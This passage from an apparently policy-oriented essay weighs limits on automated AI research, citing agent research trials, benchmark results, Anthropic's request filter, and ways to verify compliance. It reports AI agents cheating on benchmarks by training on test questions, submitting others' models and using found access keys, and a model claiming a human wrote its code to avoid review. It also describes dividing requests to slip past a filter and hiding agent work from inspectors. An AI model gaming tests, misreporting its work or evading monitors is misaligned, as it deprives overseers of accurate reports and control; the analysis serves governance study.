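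If the most capable research agents never went on sale, a government could restrict them without affecting the bank's software. But outsiders would know much less about what the agents could do, so the government would find it harder to decide when a restriction was necessary.

The interviewees were divided on red lines, by which Field and colleagues mean limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Several thought that a precise line, such as a test score, would gradually stop matching the danger it was supposed to measure, while a vague one would be hard to enforce. Others worried that a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. A former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all the interviewees favoured some kind of transparency, and five clearly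 preferred it to fixed thresholds. But thresholds also depend on transparency, because nobody could enforce a limit on automated research without reports on how much of it was happening.

Only about one in seven of the people invited took part in the interviews, and recruiting through papers on self-improvement and personal recommendations probably favoured those who take the subject seriously. Frontier company staff mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles, so the totals depend on how many of each took part. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted the transcripts by each person's position on the main questions. The interviews also predate most of the evidence below. They show that informed people commonly expected good coding agents to become AI researchers, but not what proportion of the field agrees.

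### Good engineering and poor judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the difference between ideas and execution directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data that no longer resembles the data it started with. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, chips for experiments and full access to the web. The agents could not look up the answers because the original papers were not yet public. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

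The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before seeing the results, nine of the 11 study coauthors who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

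But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

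The agents repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that could see only the finished paper. These reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. The gap in judgement might then close quickly. But the copy of the model rejected every draft, and both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment cannot show whether the copy would have recognised a good paper.

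When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in nearly all the same ways. But two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The largest uncertainty for a legal limit is how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of repeated attempts to raise a known score, which Kirgis and colleagues do not know. If most of the work consists of such attempts, agents with poor judgement could already automate a lot of it.

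### How fast the gap is closing

PostTrainBench measures how well agents can raise a model's score on a known test. The job in Claude Code's log was one of 28, each pairing one of four small models with one of seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice. The models averaged 7.5% before the agents trained them. In March 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average to 23.2%, while the versions released by the models' developers scored 51.1%. Showing the original models a few worked examples raised their average to 18.1%, so the agent's training added only about five points beyond that.

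The comparison with the developers is also unfair to the agents, which had ten hours on one chip, whereas official versions take thousands of chip-hours, according to Rank and colleagues. The agents still sometimes scored higher on narrow targets. One trained a Google model to 89% on a test of using software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google's engineers had to make their model good at many things, while the agent had to improve only one.

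Agents also sometimes cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a model that somebody else had already trained, or generating data without permission using access keys they had found. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to catch the first two kinds. A regulator who relied on such a test would need similar checks.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, reached 17.1%. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reported results for one of the small models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised Qwen3-4B's score from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. That closes about 79% of the gap between the untrained and official versions, whereas the best agent in March closed about 36%. The March figure is an average over four models, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. But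 the older GPT-5.5 reached only 27.5% on Qwen3-4B, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. The improvement is uneven, though, since the model GPT-5.6 Sol trained beat the official version at using software functions but was far behind it in creative writing.

Some researchers now train agents specifically to post-train language models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce large numbers of exercises from which a model can learn to do this. Such exercises might give regulators a clearer target than coding in general, because a company that trains a model on thousands of them is evidently preparing it for AI research. However, banning the exercises would do little about the commercial agents that already do post-training fairly well.

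Agents still often need help with tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI's figures show that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for tasks of several lengths. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would set its own research questions and need less supervision than the company's present research intern. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

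Nobody has a comparable series of measurements for research judgement. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can, in some situations, predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. They also mention an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop. Kirgis and colleagues give reasons to discount such successes. A developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that reviewers accept. Peer review is also partly random. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. Agents' judgement is probably improving, but nobody can say when it will be good enough to run a frontier research programme. A law that relied on agents having poor research judgement might become outdated without anyone noticing.

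### Anthropic's restriction on its customers

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it tried to separate ordinary coding from frontier AI development. It announced that the model would become less useful to anyone developing frontier language models, without notifying them. Under the original terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic would change the user's prompt or adjust the model internally to make it worse at this kind of work. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable's restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, did notify the user.

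The secrecy caused an immediate outcry. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and that other critics feared academics would be unable to test the model properly or use it for public-interest research. Anthropic backed down the next day. It told Wired, "We made the wrong trade-off," according to Futurism.

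Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, sets out the replacement. An automatic filter flags requests about frontier language models, such as building a pretraining pipeline, spreading training across many machines or designing AI chips. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Software that calls Fable directly receives a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has chosen a fallback model. Anthropic feared that Fable would speed up other developers without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the filter could also stop people who ignored the terms.

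Anthropic's restriction shows that a company can tell some uses apart when it runs the model on its own servers and can read the requests. But Anthropic chose tasks that are easy to recognise. A bank rarely needs a pretraining pipeline, but it constantly needs to clean data and repair failed jobs. Those tasks also make up much of an AI research project, and a filter that covered them would keep interrupting the bank's ordinary work. A determined team could also get round the narrower filter by asking for one harmless-looking function at a time and putting the pieces together itself.

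Even rare mistakes would matter, because so few requests concern frontier development. Suppose that 300 in every million do, and that a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 285 requests correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. For most of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one in 3,500 ordinary requests. Anthropic said it had put broad coverage first to launch sooner and would improve precision later. Fable's filters made odd mistakes at first. A writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and received an answer from the weaker model.

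The fallback also limited how much the restriction could achieve. A rival whose requests Anthropic flagged got answers from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable, and Opus 4.8 was already a capable research engineer. It did all the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' two projects.

Most importantly for a limit on automated AI research, the rule did not apply to Anthropic's own researchers, and Jeremy Howard challenged the company over this. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert described Anthropic's safety policies as "unevenly applied". The filter might have slowed a competitor, but it did not slow Anthropic, which had the best model and did not introduce its 14-day wait for internal research until November.

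### Four places to draw the line

A government could restrict models above a certain ability, certain uses of any model, developers with more than a certain amount of computing power, or certain users, and each choice would affect different people. Suppose a bank's software team uses a coding agent to maintain its payment system, a university group uses the same agent to train a small language model on 64 H100 chips for a month, and a frontier laboratory uses it to improve its next model.

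| Basis of the rule | Bank | University group | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | Loses any agent above the limit | Loses any agent above the limit | Loses it too, but can continue with weaker models |
| Use | Keeps the agent, with some false alarms | Depends on whether the rule covers small models | Restricted, but much work has two purposes |
| Computing power | Exempt | Exempt | Covered, whoever does the research |
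| User | Keeps the agent after an identity check | Needs approval | Covered if the rule names it |

**Ability.** Anthropic already uses an ability threshold in its own risk assessments. A model crosses it if it could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include AI. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold, partly because the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. The second reason depends on the whole company's performance, so a regulator could not check it by testing the model alone. That reason may also be weaker now, because METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled.

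A ban on models above an ability threshold would treat the bank and the laboratory alike, although only the laboratory is doing AI research. Legislators could reduce the harm to the bank by basing the threshold on research judgement, which today's coding agents mostly lack. But a bank would also pay for an agent that could tell a real trend from a lucky result, so the harm would grow again as agents improved.

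Researchers could also switch to models below the threshold. OpenAI saw something similar in August, when it moved work on its Astra model into more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed, though research on a weaker model may be less dangerous.

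A rule based on use would affect the bank only through false alarms. If it covered agents that help train any language model, it would stop the university group's harmless project, but a rule with Anthropic's focus on frontier development would probably allow it.

A use rule targets the right activity inside the frontier laboratory, but the laboratory would have to classify its own work. If an agent finds a way to run the company's models on a fifth fewer chips, customers get a cheaper service and researchers get the spare chips for experiments, so the work could count as either product development or AI research. The records might also be wrong about who did the work. In one of Anthropic's examples of Mythos 5's shortcomings, Claude tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. An inspector would need logs that neither the staff nor the agents could alter.

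**Computing power** separates the three cases most cleanly. The university group's month of training comes to about 7 × 10^22 operations, if each of its chips sustains 400 trillion operations a second. The threshold for the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill is about 150 times that. The bank might train no models, and nobody would have to read either organisation's requests to establish that it was exempt.

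However, a limit on single training runs could miss automated AI research. At the same rate, Claude Code's ten-hour job used at most about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, and a frontier laboratory could run thousands of such experiments without any of them approaching the limit. A better rule would add up all the computing power that a company uses for AI experiments and for the agents that run them. It would still miss a small group whose agents discovered a much more efficient training method, which a frontier laboratory could then adopt. By itself, the rule would also limit only an input to research rather than automated research itself.

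**Users.** Anthropic also varies its safeguards by user. It gives a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. A provider could similarly let the bank use an agent freely and require the university group to apply for approval. This would give AI companies a say in which academics may study AI, which many of Fable's critics would dislike even more than a filter.

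The frontier laboratory is its own provider, so a government would have to name it or describe companies like it in the rule. The laboratory might then move some of its research to a new subsidiary or pay the university group to do it. The bank could also start its own AI research team, and approving the bank as a customer would not reveal what that team was doing.

Another weakness of rules about customers' uses or identities is that they work only while a provider controls access to the model. In *TrainExplorer*'s tests, Claude Code averaged 30.8% with Opus 4.8 and 30.3% with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. A customer whom Anthropic turned away could therefore switch to Kimi K3 with little loss, at least for this kind of job.

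The most promising arrangement is probably to use computing power to decide which companies the law covers, and then restrict what those companies do with their agents. The law would not cover the bank or the university group, and inspectors could concentrate on a few laboratories. Amodei's proposed waiting period for frontier companies has roughly this form.

Some work at the laboratories would still serve both products and research. A government could deal with much of it by treating all changes to shared training and model-running software as research. Under a waiting period, engineers would have to use an older model for those changes, even when they only wanted to make a product cheaper. This rule would also restrict some product work, but it would directly burden only a handful of companies. A customer such as a bank would mainly see later or more expensive upgrades.

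## What a rival could observe

A government can check whether its own frontier laboratories follow a rule by demanding their records, but a foreign government has to judge from a distance unless the other country lets it send inspectors. How much it can learn from a distance depends on the kind of limit.

Training a frontier model leaves visible traces because it takes thousands of chips, which need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. A rival would have no comparable evidence of what a model can do before its owner releases it, or of how much research AI agents are doing. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing, because they use the relevant systems internally first.

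| Limit | What a rival could see from abroad | What it would need access to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | Large buildings, cooling equipment, power supply, chip sales | What the chips are computing |
| Ban on superintelligence | Signs of a large training run, abilities of released models | Abilities of unreleased models |
| Waiting period for new models | Release dates | When training ended and which model the researchers used |
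| Cap on AI's share of research | Rough staff numbers | Whether people or agents did the work |

Limits on automated research are therefore the hardest for a rival to check. A waiting period is somewhat easier to check than a cap on AI's share of the research, because checking it depends on which model ran on which date, not on whether an idea came from a person or an agent. But if the company is already selling the new model, its researchers' requests look much like its customers'. A stricter rule could let only safety testers run the model until the wait ended. Any other use would be a breach, but customers would have to wait too.

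### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A data centre differs from other buildings mainly in its cooling equipment, and a smaller site needs less of it. To find sites below 10 megawatts, a rival would depend more on sales records, building permits, informants and spies.

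Public information already reveals a lot about who owns the chips but less about where they are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible ones, accounts for 15% of all the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, so there could be hidden sites.

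A chip register would help inspectors detect missing chips. Owners would declare their existing chips, and factories would report new ones. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of sites and compare the chips' serial numbers with the register. If the register listed 10,000 chips at a site and inspectors found only 9,000, the owner would have to explain the difference.

New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because their production depends on TSMC and ASML, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking, together with controls on transfers and factories, would be technically sufficient today, though they leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. But if a government hid 50,000 existing chips before the register began, monitoring the factories would not reveal them.

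A register would help more with a cap on computing power than with a limit on automated research. The companies closest to automating their research run some of the largest and most visible data centres in the world. A rival can find those sites fairly easily and still not know what the chips inside are doing.

### Checking what a data centre computes

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance, which it calls layers. In each, a company declares how it uses its chips, and inspectors check that the declaration is true, complete and within the rules. If inspectors would catch 95% of secret work at declared sites but find only 20% of hidden sites, a government planning to cheat would build a hidden site, and its chance of being caught would be 20%.

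The first layer uses security features built into the chips. One of them, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could make the chip sign a record of the code and data behind each result, so inspectors would not have to take the company's word. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced related features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the current and next generation of AI chips will be secure enough. Replacing 4 million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion.

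Two other layers use separate devices. Network taps copy a random sample of the data that passes between servers or chips, and analog sensors measure things like electricity use. Suppose a company declares a three-month training run and supplies its code, data and intermediate results in a protected form. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random and repeat them on a separate cluster that both sides have secured. If the results roughly match, the run probably happened as declared. The inspectors then use the power readings to estimate how much computing the chips did in total. A total much larger than the declared jobs account for suggests that the company ran other work it didn't declare.

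Companies could add such devices to existing data centres, but precise readings might require one for every chip, which means millions of devices. The most thorough taps would also require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. A company might also be able to fake intermediate results that pass the repeat test, a problem researchers have only partly solved.

The remaining layers rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments already use all of these for other purposes and could start quickly. But nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team.

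| Layer | Readiness in mid-2025 | Could it detect a large secret training run? | Could it detect automated research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records signed by chips | Some features on sale, probably breakable | Yes, if secure | Only if inspectors also learn what agents were asked to do |
| Network taps | Strongest version needs new hardware | Yes, if thorough | Same condition as for signed records |
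| Power and other sensors | Unsolved technical problems | Yes, approximately | Hardly |
| Whistleblowers | Nearly ready | Probably, if many people know | Perhaps, but fewer people may know |
| Staff interviews | Nearly ready | Possibly | Possibly |
| National intelligence | In use | Often | Sometimes |

The last column follows from how each method works. Baker and colleagues designed the layers for rules on activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, of which a frontier training run is the clearest example. Automated research consists largely of running an existing model, which is also how a company serves its customers. Power readings may help inspectors tell training from running a finished model, but they can hardly show whether the model is repairing a bank's software or designing its successor.

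This weakens even some ambitious proposals. Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, monitors would first establish whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. That check suits the treaty's cap on training. But a cluster running thousands of agents that design better training methods would pass it, because the agents would be running on an existing model. The treaty therefore needs separate checks on research.

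The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published another large study of verification in July 2025, by Ben Harack and colleagues. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, who compare eight sets of proposals, it recommends chip registers, factory inspections, resident inspectors, monitoring devices on and around chips, and protection for whistleblowers. It also includes cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, but not rerunning declared jobs. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the eight proposals, which overlap a great deal, give more attention to monitoring declared chips than to finding hidden ones. They expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail first, as dangerous work comes to need fewer chips.

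### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors can detect automated research only by looking at the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that might help, including reading what people ask AI models to do, reviewing code, and allowing chips to run only approved models. The methods are meant to enforce bans on certain kinds of research, whoever carries it out. Many of them could also help enforce a limit on AI's share of research, but inspectors would then have to establish whether a person or an AI did the work, as well as what it was about.

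Resident inspectors could do some of this. Suppose a company says that its people designed the last 50 improvements to its training method. An inspector picks five, asks for the agents' logs and the staff's notes, and interviews the people named. If an agent proposed the idea, planned the experiment and wrote the analysis without the person credited, the company's account is false. But a rival would want inspectors it had chosen or at least trusted. The resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations work for the American government, and the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI don't answer to China.

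AI agents are in some ways easier to inspect than people. They leave detailed logs, and monitoring software constantly raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to employees. Scher suggests that another AI system could screen a company's code, experiment records and documents and report only possible breaches. Inspectors would have to check that the company submitted everything and that nobody, including the reviewing AI, had tampered with the review.

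Whistleblowers can reveal what nobody else knows to ask about. Scher points to a programme at America's financial regulator that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For a secret government project, he suggests offering asylum to the informant's family as well. Baker and colleagues would have foreign inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that a government could not quietly silence an employee.

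However, automation reduces the number of people who could report a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. Suppose each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 94% with 287 insiders and about 18% with 20. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and watching them. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, though that person might then become an informant.

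If insiders raised a suspicion, inspectors would need a way to follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No state has ever used this right. It may still deter cheating, but its lack of use shows how reluctant governments can be to make a formal accusation. They might prefer to ask discreetly through the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026, if both sides allowed such questions there.

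### How many researchers a small error could hide

Suppose a developer's chips could run the equivalent of two million researchers, the low end of the range that Chan and colleagues give for OpenAI. Hiding 1% of that capacity would conceal the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, far more than the number of human researchers a frontier company employs.

If inspectors could account for the chips' activity only to within 5%, as many as 100,000 automated researchers could escape notice. To keep the hidden group below 100, inspectors would have to account for 99.995% of the activity. At Chan and colleagues' central estimate of 20 million researchers, a 1% error could hide 200,000. Satellites could not detect them inside a large data centre. If the data centre uses 1,000 megawatts, 1% is 10 megawatts, which is about the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect when it stands alone.

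The developer might not have to hide any power use, because it could declare the 20,000 agents as part of its service to customers. Its declared use would then match the meter readings, and inspectors would discover the lie only by reading enough of the requests, or by checking whether the supposed customers existed and had paid.

These numbers overstate the hidden group's power. They assume models as good as expert researchers and leave out the chips that the group would need for experiments. If the group used half of its chips for experiments, only 10,000 researchers would be left. Its discoveries would also be of little use until the company put them into a model. Scher suggests that inspectors test new models for gains that the declared research cannot explain. But the company could credit a few of the discoveries to its human staff, and the gains might then look like good luck.

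Small experiments can matter too. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so the people running a secret project would eventually want a larger, more visible test. They could wait to run it until they were ready to break the limit openly.

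A limit can still be useful even if some cheating goes undetected. If two countries restrain 99% of their automated researchers and each secretly uses the other 1%, progress will probably be much slower than without an agreement. The danger is that only one of them cheats, or that each expects the other to. Whether cheating is worth the risk also depends on how quickly inspectors would notice it.

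### What a company's own figures are worth

A rival could also ask for statistics. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far companies have automated their research and how well people still supervise it. The indicators are meant mainly for companies, regulators and researchers. A foreign government would want to know how many of them it could check for itself.

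| Indicator | What a rival could check without the company's help |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests for misbehaviour | Released models only |
| Fall in the computing power needed for a given score | A rough estimate from released models |
| Number of researchers and differences in their performance | Numbers roughly, performance hardly at all |
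| Division of computing power between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | A rough estimate from spending |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Little, unless published accounts separate it |
| Staff surveys; researchers' use of time; AI's role in major decisions; lists of what agents may do without approval | Almost nothing |
| Defects in AI's work; attempts at sabotage; tests of whether supervisors would catch sabotage | Almost nothing |

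The most informative figures are generally the hardest to check. A shift of computing power from customers to internal agents would be fairly direct evidence of automation, and companies probably track these amounts closely. But they also consider them very sensitive, and someone at the company has to decide how to label each job. A rival could trust the reported split between the two uses only if signed chip records or network taps confirmed it.

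Figures from ordinary accounts are harder to falsify because tax officials, investors and suppliers see related numbers, but they are also ambiguous. Suppose a company spends $9 billion a year on computing power for research and $1 billion on staff and other costs, so computing is 90% of the total. If agents allow it to halve the other costs, computing's share rises to about 95%. The share rises to the same level if the company instead keeps all its staff and doubles its computing budget for larger training runs.

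Staff numbers can mislead a rival. AI makes each employee more productive, so a company might keep hiring until its research was almost fully automated. Lists of what AI agents may do on their own can also mislead, because they describe official policy and a company can grant exceptions.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. Under an international limit, the company's own government might also want automation understated and could help the company do it. Independent auditors would make the figures more credible at home, but a rival would presumably be wary of auditors licensed by that government. It could put more trust in several figures from different sources. If a company reported that AI did 20% of its research, while its staff shrank by a third, its chip purchases doubled and its released models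 improved faster than before, the 20% would be hard to believe.

Even honestly reported figures might not give enough warning, since many describe automation that has already happened. People might still be needed for one last task, such as choosing the direction of research, and that could slow everything else. If agents learned to do that task, most of the indicators would barely change, but progress could suddenly become much faster.

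Someone also has to decide how high these measurements can go before they trigger limits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls this a difficult problem and notes that Anthropic, which publishes several such measurements, has not proposed thresholds. Without agreed thresholds, two governments could exchange accurate figures every month and still disagree about whether either had broken its promise.

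### Nuclear tests and biological weapons

Governments have faced easier and harder versions of this problem. Instruments in other countries can record the shock waves that a nuclear explosion sends through the ground. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections were needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. Detection has since improved. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its global network of sensors recorded all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

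The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and signed it, then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work went on in an organisation that officially developed vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

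A large training run is closer to the nuclear case, since it requires equipment a rival can look for. But a nuclear explosion is itself the violation and little else looks like one, whereas a data centre is legal and looks the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

Automated AI research is closer to the biological case, because coding agents, like vaccine plants, have both permitted and forbidden uses. The Soviet example also counts against relying on informants alone. Pasechnik defected only after the convention had been in force for 14 years, even though so many people worked on the programme. A secret AI project might need far fewer people and far less time.

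AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons in one important respect, because AI agents need chips that only a few factories can make, while a laboratory can grow bacteria from a tiny sample. Governments could still write inspections into an AI agreement, which the drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention chose not to do.

### Whether inspections would give away secrets

The main security objection is that a rival's inspectors could steal what they came to check. An inspector who copied a frontier model would give his government the result of billions of dollars of research, and perhaps a powerful tool for hacking. Monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, and a list of data centres might help an enemy choose targets.

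Governments have rejected inspections for such reasons before. In 2001 the United States opposed a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that the protocol would endanger national security and companies' confidential information while doing little to catch cheats.

Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors do not have to see the secrets. The two sides could build a small computing cluster together. The inspectors would provide and protect the machines, so that the host could not rig the tests. The host would control the building and everything that left it, so that the inspectors could not take the model away. The model and data would go into the cluster, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. For monitoring devices, both sides could agree on a simple public design, take apart random samples and keep the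 devices off the internet. In response to the concern about target lists, they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

These are good answers in principle, but companies and governments have not yet built or seriously tested many of the necessary technologies. An American official would have to trust that Chinese engineers, with years to prepare, would find no flaw in the equipment guarding America's most valuable models. Chinese officials would have the same worry about American engineers, and they might be less willing than the Americans to admit foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues recommend trial programmes in which experts try to defeat the equipment. Governments could start these trials now on their own companies' chips, without an agreement.

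The objection is stronger for automated research than for large training runs. Inspectors can check the size of a run from the amount of computing it used, but they may have to understand a discovery to check who made it. An inspector who learns a better training method this way can remember it without copying a file. Scher's automated reviewer, which would report only breaches, might avoid this problem if both governments trusted it.

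## How much economic and scientific value lies beyond the limit

A government that admits foreign inspectors risks exposing some of its secrets. If it keeps to the limit, it also gives up whatever the forbidden systems would have produced. That loss depends on how much of AI's value is available to companies within the limit.

AI's value has three parts: what existing models would yield if everyone who could benefit used them, what better models could add below the limit, and what only superintelligence or automated AI research could provide. In a hospital, for example, doctors could already use existing models to draft letters and summarise records, but many do not. A better model below the limit might plan treatments and catch errors that today's models miss. A superintelligence might work out how to stop people ageing, which would remove the need for most hospital beds.

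Which benefits are blocked depends on the kind of limit. A ban on superintelligence would put some benefits out of reach for as long as it lasted. A waiting period or a cap on AI's share of research would mostly delay them. A hospital, for example, would get the same model months or years later, too late for patients who died in the meantime.

Nobody has measured the value beyond the limit. Economists can estimate what an existing product is worth from what people pay for it and how much time it saves them, but they have no such data for a system that nobody has built. Growth models rely on assumptions instead. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that many models in which machines can do every task predict growth of 20% a year or more, and some predict infinite output in a finite time. Most economists who study AI, however, do not consider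 recursive self-improvement. Ten years of 20% growth would make an economy about six times as large, compared with only a third larger at 3%. Results this far apart give little guidance on what a limit would cost.

### What existing models could still yield

Existing models already generate a lot of revenue. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's recurring revenue had topped $65 billion a year, and in September Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Revenue leaves out consumer surplus, the benefit users get beyond what they pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates this at $172 billion a year in the United States by early 2026, or roughly half a percent of national output. It also reports that about 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch.

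Companies have found it easier to adopt AI than to profit from it. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Software shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* These figures roughly fit a case where writing code is a little over a third of the work behind a release and AI has not sped up the rest. In that case, even a model that wrote code instantly would raise releases by less than 60%. Someone would still have to decide what to build, test it with users and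 persuade people to install it.

Optimists could see this gap as value that companies will gain once they reorganise their work, as factories eventually did around electric motors. It may also mean that the extra code was not worth much. The evidence does not show which explanation is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between industries.

Existing abilities are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a job that costs $150 in model use today would cost about $12 in a year and less than $1 in two. Many uses that are too expensive now would become worthwhile, even if no model could do more than today's best. A narrow limit would let most of this price decline continue, although slower research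 at the frontier companies might slow it. MIRI's treaty would restrict much of the research that lowers prices.

### What better models could add

The best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelance projects, has risen from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some reports give 16.1%, which was the score when evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

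Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes fairly close to measuring commercial value, because clients had paid for the original work. The average project price was $633 and the median was $200. Human experts judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI agent's version. These experts are hard to replace with AI, since an automated judge rated GPT-5.5 almost three times as highly as people did. Estimates of AI's economic value that rely on AI graders may therefore be much too high.

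A score of 15.8% would not save a typical client money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each project. If every attempt used the full amount, a client who gave the agent all 240 projects would spend about $950 for each acceptable result, and would have to separate those results from the failures. A client who chose only the kinds of work that agents do well would pay much less for each acceptable result.

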